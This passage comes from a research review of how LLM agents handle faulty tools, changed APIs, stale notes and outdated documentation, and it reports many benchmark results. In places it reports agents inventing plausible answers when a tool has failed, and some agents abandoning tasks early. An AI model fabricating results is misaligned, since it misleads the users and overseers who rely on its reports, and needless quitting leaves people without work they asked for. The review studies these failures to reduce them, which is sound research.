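Among the six open models tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery from faults. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, and these came from several developers and differ in more than size.

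### Tools that fail often

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made faults far more common, giving each tool call a 40% chance of going wrong, up to five faults per task. It tested seven models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks, and success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations. The largest drop was 46.7 percentage points, from 71.9% to 25.2%, for the small model Qwen3-4B on one set of retail tasks. The one increase came from a set of only 50 tasks and is within the noise, as are several of the smallest drops.

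Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a 40% fault rate is a severe stress test. They also tested Qwen3-4B at lower rates. It completed about 64% of the retail tasks with no faults, 53% with faults in 5% of calls, and 49% with faults in 10% of calls.

Stale values are one of the nine kinds of fault in Bench2Robust. Qwen3-4B completed 28.9% of tasks with stale values but only 14.9% of those in which a changed schema caused an error. This fits Kraishan's finding about end states. A call that returns an error does not carry out the requested action, whereas with a stale value the action still takes place and only the information the agent reads is wrong.

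In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), Aayush Gupta injected timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and changed schemas into simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping tasks. Simpler agent designs held up better under stress than more complex ones. Gupta also concludes that success on a single run overstates an agent's reliability by 20% to 40%. The low agreement between Kraishan's fault-free runs supports this, since an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt even when nothing has changed.

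*ToolRobustBench* (2026), with 15,456 test cases, also reports that high success without faults does not predict success with them. Success fell most when the researchers altered the tools' outputs. When they combined two kinds of change, the effect could not be inferred from the more damaging one alone. This matters when a provider renames fields and changes their meaning in the same update.

### Telling the agent that tools can fail

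Prompt warnings against trusting tools too much have had mixed results. Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 percentage points for the standard model and 2.5 points for the reasoning variant, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. For corrupted values alone, the detection rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

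*Tools Fail* (2024), an earlier paper by Sun and colleagues, found that a short disclaimer in the prompt did help models detect faulty tool outputs. It tested models with a deliberately broken calculator and with faulty tools for planning actions in a simulated physical environment. The models often accepted wrong outputs that carried no error message. Kraishan suggests that the warning's effect differed because the tasks were different. Sun and colleagues asked their models to accept or reject one output, while the agents in the later experiment had to spot the fault during a longer job.

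In ToolMaze, the agents were in the middle of longer jobs too, and the warning still raised every model's overall score. On tasks with a temporary wrong result, success rose from 7% to 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 6% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ToolMaze prompt is much more specific than Kraishan's single line. It includes instructions to check that fields are present and values are reasonable, a note that different combinations of tools may do the same job, and guidance on when to stop. The better result may be due to this detail or to how obvious the faults were, and neither study separates the two explanations.

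Chen and colleagues gave the agent written guidance on recovering from errors. The guidance lists which tools can replace which, sets rules for retrying and giving up, and records how often agents had recovered from each type of error with each tool. On 402 retail tasks kept out of training, it raised Qwen3-4B's success rate under faults from 20.1% to 36.9%. Training the model to recover, without the guidance, raised the rate to 26.4%, and combining the two raised it to 40.8%. The researchers trained each model only once.

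The guidance raised success by 18 to 25 points when a call timed out, hit a rate limit, met a server error or returned a malformed response. It raised success by only 2.7 points when the tool returned stale values, and lowered it by 4.6 points when the tool returned a factual error. The guidance covers what to do after a failure, so it is of little use when the agent doesn't know a call has failed.

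### Why the figures cannot be pooled

The experiments agree that performance with working tools says little about performance with faulty ones. Those that measured noticing or recovery also agree that agents handle a fault much better when the tool reports it. But each study counts something different:

| Study | Setting | How often faults occur | What it counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
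| *Tools Fail* | Broken calculator, simulated planning | A single faulty output to judge | Outputs correctly rejected | Models often accept silent errors |
| *ReliabilityBench* | Four simulated service domains | At adjustable levels | Correct end states | One run overstates reliability by 20–40% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Chains of 5 to 15 tool calls | At chosen tools, on the first call or all calls | Correct recovery steps | 37 points less recovery from wrong results than from errors |
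| Chen and colleagues | Customer service, function calling | 40% of calls | Completed tasks | Up to 46.7 points fewer completed tasks |
| Kraishan | Requests over several turns | Once per task | Noticing and end states, separately | 32.5 points less noticing of wrong values than of errors |

The 37-point gap in ToolMaze and Kraishan's 32.5-point gap measure different behaviors. Kraishan counted how often an agent commented on a fault, and Zhu and colleagues counted how often it took the right next step. An agent can do either without the other, so an average of the two numbers would have no clear meaning. The models and the severity of the faults also differ between the studies.

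The researchers chose how often the tools failed, so none of these percentages estimates how often a deployed agent fails. To estimate that, an operator would have to combine the percentages with how often the agent's own services change.

### When no working path remains

The closest equivalent of a closed API in these experiments is a tool that fails permanently and has no substitute. The agent should then stop and tell the user which step it could not complete. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* points out that a person or another program can act on an honest report of missing data, but not on an invented answer that looks real.

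ToolMaze includes 100 tasks in which the tools form a single chain with no alternatives. In one version of each task, a tool returns a permanent error. The 12 possible messages include "Tool Permanently Removed", "Feature Discontinued" and "Data Source Retired", all with status 410, which the theatre's platform also returned. Others concern suspended accounts, expired licences and exhausted quotas. Zhu and colleagues do not report results separately for each message.

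With the standard prompt, no model handled more than 9 of these 100 tasks correctly. The same models did far better when the missing tool had a substitute:

| Model | Substitute exists | No substitute | No substitute, with warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 5% | 39% |
| GLM-5.1 | 67% | 3% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 6% | 21% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 6% | 14% |
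| Qwen3.5-397B | 39% | 3% | 16% |

ToolMaze counts a run as failed if the agent calls later tools that depend on the broken one. An agent that carried on and openly reported the gap would presumably fail too, so the low scores do not show that the agents lied. Some of the failures may also come from following instructions, since the standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request and never mentions stopping. The prompt does, however, forbid the agent to report a step as done without a result from the tool.

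Adding a prompt instruction to stop when no tool could do a required step raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 9% to 60% on tasks with permanent errors and no alternative path. Its average success did not improve on permanent-error tasks where another path existed, so the instruction helped it stop when it should but did not help it work around the fault.

An agent can also give up too early. Chen and colleagues included episodes with no working path in training but gave no reward for stopping correctly, because such a reward might have taught the agent to abandon tasks it could finish. They tested only on tasks that an agent can complete, so their scores do not show whether training taught the model when to stop. A fair test needs both kinds of task, as in ToolMaze, because an agent that always stopped would get full marks on tasks with no working path and none on the rest.

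All three studies also limit each fault to a single task. A real shutdown affects every later run, and some of those runs may start from notes written while the service still worked. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a real shutdown because its tools disappear or change over time. The best system tested completed 42.3% of the tasks.

The theatre's agent faced the combination that was hardest in ToolMaze, a permanent fault that looks like a valid result when no other tool is available. With the standard prompt, no model got more than 5 of 100 such tasks right. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 54 right, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 12 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 6. The data in those tasks had visible flaws, such as a negative price, whereas an empty list of replies looks plausible.

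## Experiments on agents relying on old notes, skills and observations

In the fault-injection experiments, a tool gave the agent false information. An agent can also form a stale belief on its own if it saves a call that worked or a value it read, then relies on it after the service has changed.

Agents keep notes because notes help them complete tasks. Du cites a test with tasks that build on one another over several sessions. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of them, while agents that relied on a long context alone completed about 45%. Deleting every note would therefore avoid stale beliefs, but agents would complete far fewer tasks like these.

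A stale note is hard to recognise because the agent saved the procedure when it worked, and the text stays the same when the service changes. A search of the agent's memory still finds the note because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, a stale memory can remain highly relevant to the request. Software can repair a skill after a failed run, but *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) warns that a skill may go stale without leaving any error log. Summarising notes makes staleness even harder to spot. Du describes how each round of compression drops rare details, and these can easily include the date of a test or the version it applied to.

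An API change can break more tasks for an agent that has stored memories and skills based on the old version. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a statistics API starts to require an extra argument, `method="pearson"`. An agent with no stored skills may recover after one failed call, but the change may break several tasks for an agent that has the old call in its memory and a saved report-writing skill built on it. Qian and colleagues examined 15 public benchmarks and found none that applied one change to agents with different stored histories. They argue for such a test but do not run one.

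### Δτ-Bench: one tool collection in six versions

The largest experiment on changing tools is Δτ-Bench, which Qiao and colleagues published in October 2026. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, such as booking artists for events. Each domain has a simulated service with its own database. A second language model plays the user and reveals some details only when the agent asks.

The first version of the collection has 892 tools. To make each later version, the researchers renamed tools or their parameters, split one tool into several, or merged several into one. They retired some of the old tools and kept others beside their replacements. Each new version dropped between 15% and 24% of the previous version's tools and modified roughly another fifth. The researchers also deliberately made some descriptions incomplete or out of date.

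An agent completes a task if the database ends up with all the required changes. Unwanted extra changes do not count against it, so the scores may be slightly too high.

GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, completed 42.3% of the 397 test tasks, the highest score. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 41.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 33.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 30.0%. GPT-5.5 without Codex completed 31.7%, so the choice of harness changed its score by 10.6 points.

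### How much of the failure comes from change

The 42.3% does not measure how much changes between versions hurt performance, because the models in that comparison carried no skills over from earlier versions. Each version was a large, unfamiliar collection of tools. An agent could fail because it picked the wrong tool, filled in an argument incorrectly or never asked the user for a necessary detail. Codex with GPT-5.5 found 90% of the tools it needed, but only about one in five of the tools it retrieved was relevant.

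To find out where the difficulty lay, Qiao and colleagues gave an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, shorter and shorter lists of tools. Success rose each time, first when they removed tools from other domains, then when they removed tools the task never used, and finally when they left only the relevant tools of the current version. Adding the ideal sequence of calls brought no further improvement, so the remaining problem was that the agent didn't use the right tools correctly even when it had them.

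A separate test comes closer to measuring the cost of stale knowledge. Agents started with the same skill library, built for version 1, and the researchers varied only how they maintained it from version 2 on:

| Upkeep of the skill library | DeepSeek-V3.2: success | DeepSeek-V3.2: tokens per task | GPT-5.5: success | GPT-5.5: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 0 | 39.6% | 0 |
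| Complete rebuild for each version | 34.6% | 1.27 million | 39.0% | 1.45 million |
| Selective updates | 36.8% | 0.77 million | 40.8% | 1.01 million |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 2.9 points lower and GPT-5.5 scored 1.2 points lower when the skill library was left untouched through five rounds of change than when it was updated selectively. The GPT-5.5 gap is about five of the 397 test tasks, so it may be due to chance. By this measure, most failures on Δτ-Bench come from general difficulty and only a few from outdated skills.

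The harm from stale information could well be greater with real services. A language model proposed the changes in Δτ-Bench, and the researchers kept only those that left every capability of the old tools available in some form. The benchmark therefore doesn't include a complete shutdown like the one in the theatre example. It also doesn't include cases where a name stays the same but its meaning is deliberately changed.

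### Skills carried from one version to the next

Qiao and colleagues also compared four existing methods that agents use to write and improve their own skills, all with DeepSeek-V3.2. In version 1, every method beat an agent without skills. But AutoSkill, which keeps a library and merges new lessons into old skills, did worse than the agent without skills in versions 3 and 5.

The researchers separately analyzed tasks whose best solution had become longer or costlier since the previous version, using a score that rewards both success and short paths. In version 3, AutoSkill and another method, EvoSkill, scored zero, while the agent without skills scored 11.1% when length was measured by the number of calls. The two zeros suggest that few tasks fell into this group, so the result is weak evidence that old skills prevented recovery. Of the four methods, SkillOpt had the highest success rate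 in every version, but it used about three million tokens per task to build and improve its skills.

The researchers' own method, STEWARD, records which tools each skill needs. When a tool disappears, STEWARD marks the skills that depend on it as inactive but keeps them in case the tool returns. After each version change, it edits individual skills based on new successful runs and leaves the rest unchanged. During a task, it gives the agent current tools and the skills that use them.

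STEWARD completed an average of 39.0% of the tasks over the six versions, compared with 36.4% for SkillOpt. From version 2 on, the other methods used 1.2 to 5.5 times as many tokens on upkeep as STEWARD did. On tasks whose best solution had become longer or costlier, STEWARD scored about five points higher on average than the best of the other methods.

Much of STEWARD's success came from access to current tools. Letting the agent search for more tools during a task raised its success rate by 8.7 points. Searching only for more skills brought little improvement, because a saved procedure is of little use if the agent cannot see the tools that now carry it out. Skill search helped more when the best solution had become longer, where adding it to tool search raised the combined score for success and short paths by 11.4 points.

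*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts stale calls directly, meaning attempts to use a command that worked earlier but no longer does. With a persistent memory, most models made fewer of them:

| Model | Stale calls per task without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 |

The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may mean it saved outdated commands and failed to correct them. Under heavier stress, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer stale calls because they abandoned the task early, so a low count is not always a good sign.

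### Whether agents notice that time has passed

An agent may also reuse an observation from earlier in the same conversation. Whether that is safe depends on how much time has passed, but *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) notes that a language model observes tokens, not elapsed time. The model can't tell a five-second pause from a five-day one unless the harness adds a date.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested what models do when they have the date. They wrote sample conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on the result. GPT-4o generated many more from these samples, and the researchers kept 1,864 after filtering out the poor ones. The topics ranged from archived records to share prices. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long pause before the last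 question.

At least five people judged whether the agent in each case should call the tool again or answer from the earlier result. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. They scored each model by averaging two rates, how often it called the tool when it should have and how often it didn't call the tool when it shouldn't have. A model that always called the tool, or never did, would score 50%.

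Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Timestamps led most models to make more tool calls, whether or not people wanted one. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models estimate the age of a result by the number of turns since it appeared, not by the time elapsed.

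Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces mentioned a timestamp, which supports that interpretation. Models can usually do arithmetic with dates when asked, but they have difficulty here because they aren't asked to.

In the staleness formula, risk depends on the age of the information multiplied by its rate of change. A timestamp gives the agent only the age, so the agent still has to estimate whether a fare or an archived record is likely to have changed since then.

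A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but hardly helped most other models. Training on the human judgements greatly improved open models of up to 8 billion parameters. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

The more recent *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents when a user returns to a conversation after a break. Four systems checked a clock tool in 93.5% of cases when the user's message omitted the date, but in only 17.9% when the message included it, which is reasonable because they already had the date. These agents evidently recognise that they need to know the date. They must then decide whether to fetch old data again, and the agents studied by Cheng and colleagues got that decision wrong.

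### Memories that a newer fact has replaced

*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) separately tests two situations in which a stale memory can mislead an agent. In one, the memory is the only source, as when a user asks for "my usual airline" and the agent remembers an airline the user has since abandoned. In the other, a tool also provides the current information, as when a calendar gives the correct meeting room and the agent's memory gives an old one. An agent that follows its memory in the second case does worse than it would with no memory.

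Agents have trouble even when a newer fact is in the same memory. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without saying so. A user who cycles to work, for instance, mentions months later that she has broken her leg. The researchers then asked each system three kinds of question:

- whether the old fact still holds ("Does the user still commute by bicycle?");
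- a request that assumes it does ("Since the user cycles every day, plan the bicycle's maintenance");
- a request that mentions neither fact but depends on the new one ("Suggest a commute for this week").

| System | Asked directly | Request assumes the old fact | Request depends on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
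| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a fact as outdated when asked about it, but seldom flagged the problem when a request relied on that fact. An operator's standing instructions can also rely on outdated facts. For example, an agent told to "post the weekly notice through the old endpoint" may comply even if its notes show that the endpoint has closed.

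The systems also did worse when the new fact made the old one obsolete only indirectly, as the broken leg does. Similarly, when a provider replaces its login system, it invalidates every saved procedure that begins by logging in, including those whose notes don't mention the login.

CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, settles such conflicts when new information arrives. It searches for older memories that the new information might affect and marks each one as current, stale, replaced or uncertain. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from the first two kinds of question. On requests that implicitly depended on the new fact, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM still scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without it. The facts in STALE are about people's lives, so these percentages don't measure how an agent would handle a changed API.

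Finding the new fact is often not the main obstacle. Chao and colleagues examined another memory system, LightMem, which retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions about the old fact. But of the outdated entries it found when new information arrived, it marked only 3.3% as needing an update, so it kept both old and new versions. In one test in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent retrieved the current value in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval barely changed that rate.

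*Supersede* (2026) cites OpenAI's own evaluation, in which ChatGPT's memory correctly updated outdated context 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024. OpenAI has released neither the test nor its method, so outsiders cannot compare the figure with the STALE scores.

### Changes between a check and an action

Even a fresh observation can go stale before the agent acts on it. For example, a fare may rise after the agent chooses a flight but before it pays. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

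*Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and found that such a change was possible in 56 of them. This figure doesn't show how often the change happened. An attacker or an ordinary update may cause it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how part of a web page can load late and move the buttons, so that the agent clicks on something else.

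*Mind the Gap* combined three defences, which were rewriting prompts, monitoring the state of the environment, and fusing the check and the action into a single tool. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that together they reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. Where a service allows it, the agent can also send its assumption with the request, for example "book this seat only if the fare is still $300". The service then checks the fare at the moment of booking.

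### What to store with each note

These experiments suggest that an agent should save more than the fact itself. For the calendar agent that wrote `attendees`, a fuller note might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Belief | Participants go in the field `attendees` |
| Source | A successful call on March 3, after which the stored event showed all three participants |
| Date of the source | March 3, 2026 |
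| Depends on | The tool `create_event`, with a checksum of its definition on that date |
| Valid until | The checksum changes, or 30 days pass |

Renaming the field to `guests` changes the calendar tool's definition and therefore its checksum, so the harness could have used the dependency to mark the note as inactive before the agent read it. The checksum would stay the same if the tool's behaviour changed but its definition didn't, so the note also needs an expiry date and a source that the agent can test again. The source entry here describes such a test, in which the agent read the event back and counted the participants.

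The harness should compare the dates and checksums itself, because the models that Cheng and colleagues tested made poor use of timestamps. It should also put the result of the comparison where the agent will read it. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents rarely acted on useful information they came across while working. When the same kind of information was in the task prompt, the success rate rose from 55.9% to 76.3%.

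Recording dependencies also allows one discovery to correct several notes. In *PACMI*, each memory links to the evidence and other memories it rests on, so a change in one carries over to the memories that depend on it. *PACMI* also keeps old memories as history, since a user may later ask what used to be true. Its benchmark of 100 cases supplies the links, but an operator would have to create them. This is fairly easy for skills, because the saved procedure names the tools it calls.

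Such records are not yet common. The survey *SoK* (2026) found that current systems mostly cannot detect drift before a skill fails. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) proposes a monitor that identifies which of a skill's assumptions about its environment no longer hold. The paper recommends that someone review suggested repairs before use, especially those that affect authentication or schemas.

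*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes Unbrowse, a working marketplace where agents share skills, which are procedures for calling websites' internal APIs. Every six hours, a background program calls the endpoints that are safe to read and compares the replies with the stored schemas. If it confirms that an endpoint has failed, the marketplace hides the skill from searches until a new check succeeds. Its builders do not report how many stale skills these checks catch. The program cannot test a skill that books or pays for something, because the test itself would make the booking or payment.

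## Trials of supplying current documentation or updating the model

The most direct way to correct a model's outdated information is to put current documentation into its context. The alternative is to update its weights. Researchers have tested both methods mainly on code that uses software libraries, where they can run the output to check it.

### How well models follow a documented change

*When LLMs Lag Behind* tested 11 models on 270 real changes to eight Python libraries, all in versions released after December 2023. The changes covered 45 deprecated, 128 modified and 97 new functions. For each change, the model had to write a short example that used the function correctly. The prompt always described the change, for instance that SciPy had removed its `histogram` function and programmers should call NumPy's instead. In a second condition, the prompt also contained the function's documentation.

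*When LLMs Lag Behind* reports two rates. The adoption rate is the share of all examples that make at least some use of the change, even with wrong parameters. The executable rate is the share of those adopting examples that run without an error. Examples that ignore the change don't count towards the executable rate, so it overstates how often a programmer gets usable code. The last column of this table, calculated from the study's counts, includes every example:

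| What the prompt contained | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Adopts the change and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, with instructions to reason first and then review the code | 95% | 74% | 67% |

The study reports that the last step improved the executable rate by 11% in relative terms, or about 7.5 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the review, in which the model compares its code with the documentation and rewrites the code if necessary. Having the model reason first added less than 2 points.

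Documentation sometimes made results worse. With modified functions, it lowered GPT-4o mini's executable rate from 78% to 70% and CodeLlama-13B's from 42% to 14%. The review instructions raised CodeLlama-13B's rate to 64%.

Modified functions were also the hardest overall. With documentation, only 58% of the adopting examples ran. The researchers suspect a conflict between memory and context, in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. A modified function keeps most of its old form, so the model tends to use the old parameters. A deprecated function is easier because the model often already knows the replacement.

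Even with the review, the model did not adopt the change in 195 examples. It left out the change altogether in 42.1% of these, used only the old function in 16.4%, and mixed old and new in 12.3%. For example, when the prompt asked for NumPy's new `unique_values` function, GPT-4o mini called the older `unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name.

In another 781 examples, the code adopted the change but failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about what the function does caused 16%. But 47.9% came from syntax errors and other ordinary mistakes unrelated to the change. The benchmark has no matching set of unchanged functions, so it cannot show how many of the failures came from a conflict with memory.

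The training data for all 11 models ends before December 2023, and most of the models are small, so current models would probably score much higher. The distinction between adopting a change and using it correctly still matters when testing them.

### Which parts of the documentation help

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, tested what a model needs to know about an unfamiliar function. They collected functions from 20 Python libraries that were new or had changed since December 2023. For each model, they kept only tasks that it failed three times without help. This left 1,670 tasks for their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which dates from 2024. They then supplied different parts of the documentation:

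| Information supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

Examples also worked better than names and parameters for the five other models tested. A provider that can add only one thing to a page should therefore add a working example. Explanations alone were almost useless, probably because they may not contain the exact call.

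Examples are less reliable when an existing function has changed, because an example may not include the parameter that changed. Adding the full list of parameters to the examples raised success from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed functions, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. For the calendar service that renamed `attendees`, the most useful page would show a complete call with `guests` and state that the old name no longer works.

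In these tests, the prompt supplied information about only the right function, but an agent usually has to search for that information. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the five best search results from an index, success fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Part of the loss came from searches that missed the function. On 960 tasks where the search did find it, success was still 6.4 points lower than with the information supplied directly. The search may have returned only part of the entry, or the other results may have distracted the model.

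### Always in the prompt or fetched on demand

Coding agents can get documentation in several ways. Many read a file called `AGENTS.md` in the project folder, and its text is in the prompt on every turn. An agent can also load a skill (a bundle of instructions and documentation written by someone else) or query a documentation server over MCP, but it first has to decide to do so.

Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, compared the first two in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. The tasks required Next.js 16 functions that were not in the models' training data.

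| Set-up | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Skill available | 53% |
| Skill available, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md` | 100% |

Vercel doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks, but all of its published pass rates fit a set of 19. If there were 19 tasks, the index beat the instructed skill by four, a gap that could be due to chance. It beat no documentation by nine, which is much harder to explain by chance. Even a perfect score on 19 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of about 85%.

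Without an instruction, the agent did not load the skill in 56% of cases, a percentage that is not possible if each of the 19 tasks was run once. The failure to load the skill explains only part of the poor result. With the instruction, the agent loaded the skill at least 95% of the time and gained 26 points. At the same gain per use, loading it in 44% of cases should have added about 12 points, or two tasks out of 19. The agent may have loaded the skill mostly for tasks it could solve anyway, or the task set may be too small to show the gain.

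The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Vercel told the agent that it must use the skill, the agent read the documentation first and wrote one page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's settings. When told to explore the project first, it wrote the page and changed the settings.

The winning `AGENTS.md` file held an 8-kilobyte list of where to find each documentation page on the local disk, along with an instruction to prefer these pages to what the model learned in training. It didn't include the pages themselves, so the agent still had to open the right one. Because the file combined the list with the instruction, the test can't separate their effects.

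Google's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) tested Gemini models with and without a skill on 117 prompts that asked for code using the Gemini API. The skill links to the documentation and describes the current models and software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that programs use to call the API. With the skill, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less.

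Google counted an answer as a failure only if it used an old SDK. Code that used the new SDK but crashed would have passed, so the 96.6% is more like the adoption rate in *When LLMs Lag Behind* than a measure of how often the code worked. Every prompt was also about the Gemini API, and the models received the standard instructions from Google's coding agent. Both conditions may have made the models more likely than Vercel's agent to load the skill.

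Some of the remaining failures came from prompts that specified Gemini 2.0 models. The models tested in *STALE* had similar trouble with requests based on an outdated fact.

A week later, Google published a result for the skill combined with a documentation server. *Improve coding agents’ performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a pass rate of 96.3% and 63% fewer tokens per correct answer than plain prompting. The pass rate is almost the same as for the skill alone in March, though the two sets of tasks may differ. Nguyen gives no separate figures for the server and the skill.

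Tokens per correct answer fall when more answers are correct, so the 63% saving may not mean that the agent used fewer tokens per attempt. If plain prompting succeeded 28.2% of the time, as in the March test, the agent used about 26% more tokens per attempt.

Both vendors were testing their own products. In their tests, current coding agents could use new documentation well once they had it, which the older models in *When LLMs Lag Behind* often could not. Both vendors tested only how agents write code, not how they call a live service to do a job.

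### Keeping the supplied documentation current

A skill can go stale like any other copy of information. Schmid and McDonald concede that users have to update the Gemini skill by hand and that old versions left in their projects could eventually do more harm than good. Links to the provider's pages go out of date more slowly than copied facts, but they help only if the agent follows them.

Since version 16.2, Next.js has avoided the problem by shipping its documentation inside the package, so each project has a local copy of the pages for the version it uses. The default `AGENTS.md` file warns agents that the interfaces "may all differ from your training data" and tells them to read the relevant guide before writing code. In version 16.3, Next.js also removed the knowledge-base tools from its MCP server.

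Bundling works for a library because the code and its documentation arrive and change together. An operator who uses Vercel's method for a web service has to refresh the documentation on a schedule, as with any other index.

The provider's own page may also be wrong or incomplete. An agent can then learn how a tool behaves by trying it. Wu, Meij and Yilmaz (2026), in *Beyond Static Toolsets*, built a system called ContDa that rewrites tool descriptions as a collection of tools changes. According to Bingo-W's *ContDa*, the repository that holds the code, the system works through each new version of the collection as follows:

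1. For every new tool, a language model proposes requests that a user might make.
2. The system calls the tool with these requests and records the replies.
3. The model analyses the replies and rewrites the tool's description.
4. The system groups similar tools and adds short notes on how they differ.

The notes also record which tool to prefer and which to use as a fallback, because an agent given a new tool can stop using an older one that worked. Wu and colleagues call this tension the stability–adaptation dilemma. In tests on extended versions of StableToolBench and RestBench, ContDa improved average performance, and the agent failed only a limited number of tasks it had solved before.

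A description based on real replies can correct errors that the provider has not noticed. But the published code makes its trial calls to new tools, so an old tool that changes its behaviour without changing its name would presumably keep its old description until someone triggered a new test. The code can also simulate replies from a tool that does not respond, as StableToolBench does, but in a working system this would hide a shutdown. As with saved skills, a trial call may also book or pay for something.

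ToolObserver, a related system, avoids trial calls. According to the company Samaya AI, it updates the documentation using the calls an agent already makes during its task. The agent then runs again with the new text until no further updates occur. The system comes from *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark of tools with incomplete documentation, so the published tests do not cover documentation that was once correct but is now outdated. Learning only from calls and replies could also make the documentation misleading. If a tool returns an empty list after a shutdown, as in the theatre example, the system could write "usually returns no replies" into the description.

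Agents could also share their corrections, as they share skills in the Unbrowse marketplace. If one agent discovered that `attendees` is now `guests`, every other agent could avoid the same failure. But a false correction would spread just as easily, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistaken complaints did in AI Village. A shared store therefore needs to record each correction's source and date, as an agent's own notes should, so that another agent or a person can repeat the test.

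### Editing the model

Retraining a model on recent code would update the information it has learned, but retraining is expensive and would have to be repeated after every round of changes. Model editing is cheaper and changes a small part of the weights to correct one piece of that information. Liu and colleagues list CodeUpdateArena, which used artificial API updates, as an earlier benchmark for model editing.

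Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, used real ones. They started from the 145 deprecated functions in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* and collected more than 3,000 pieces of code for which one of three small models consistently wrote the deprecated call. The models have between 1.3 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers applied ten editing methods and measured four things:

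- **Effectiveness:** whether the edited model writes the new call for the same code;
- **Generalisation:** whether it does so after a rewording of that code;
- **Portability:** whether it does so in different code that needs the same function;
- **Specificity:** whether its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same.

AdaLoRA, which trains small additions to the model's attention layers, had the best results on the first three measures. It corrected the model's call for at least 98% of the original prompts in all three models, but it also changed the call for roughly half of the unrelated prompts. An operator who used it to update a model's knowledge of one function could damage its knowledge of many others.

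Lin and colleagues reduced this damage with a variant called AdaLoRA-L, which first measures how strongly each layer responds to each function. Layers that matter for all functions probably hold general knowledge, so the method leaves them unchanged and edits only layers that matter specifically for the function in question. An edit takes about four seconds on average.

They also compared editing with a much simpler remedy from *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*. A program checks the model's answer against a list of deprecated functions. If it finds one, it deletes the call and everything after it, inserts the new name and has the model continue from there. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, the largest of the three models:

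| Remedy | New name, same code | New name, different code | Whole line correct, different code | Unrelated calls unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 71.4% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
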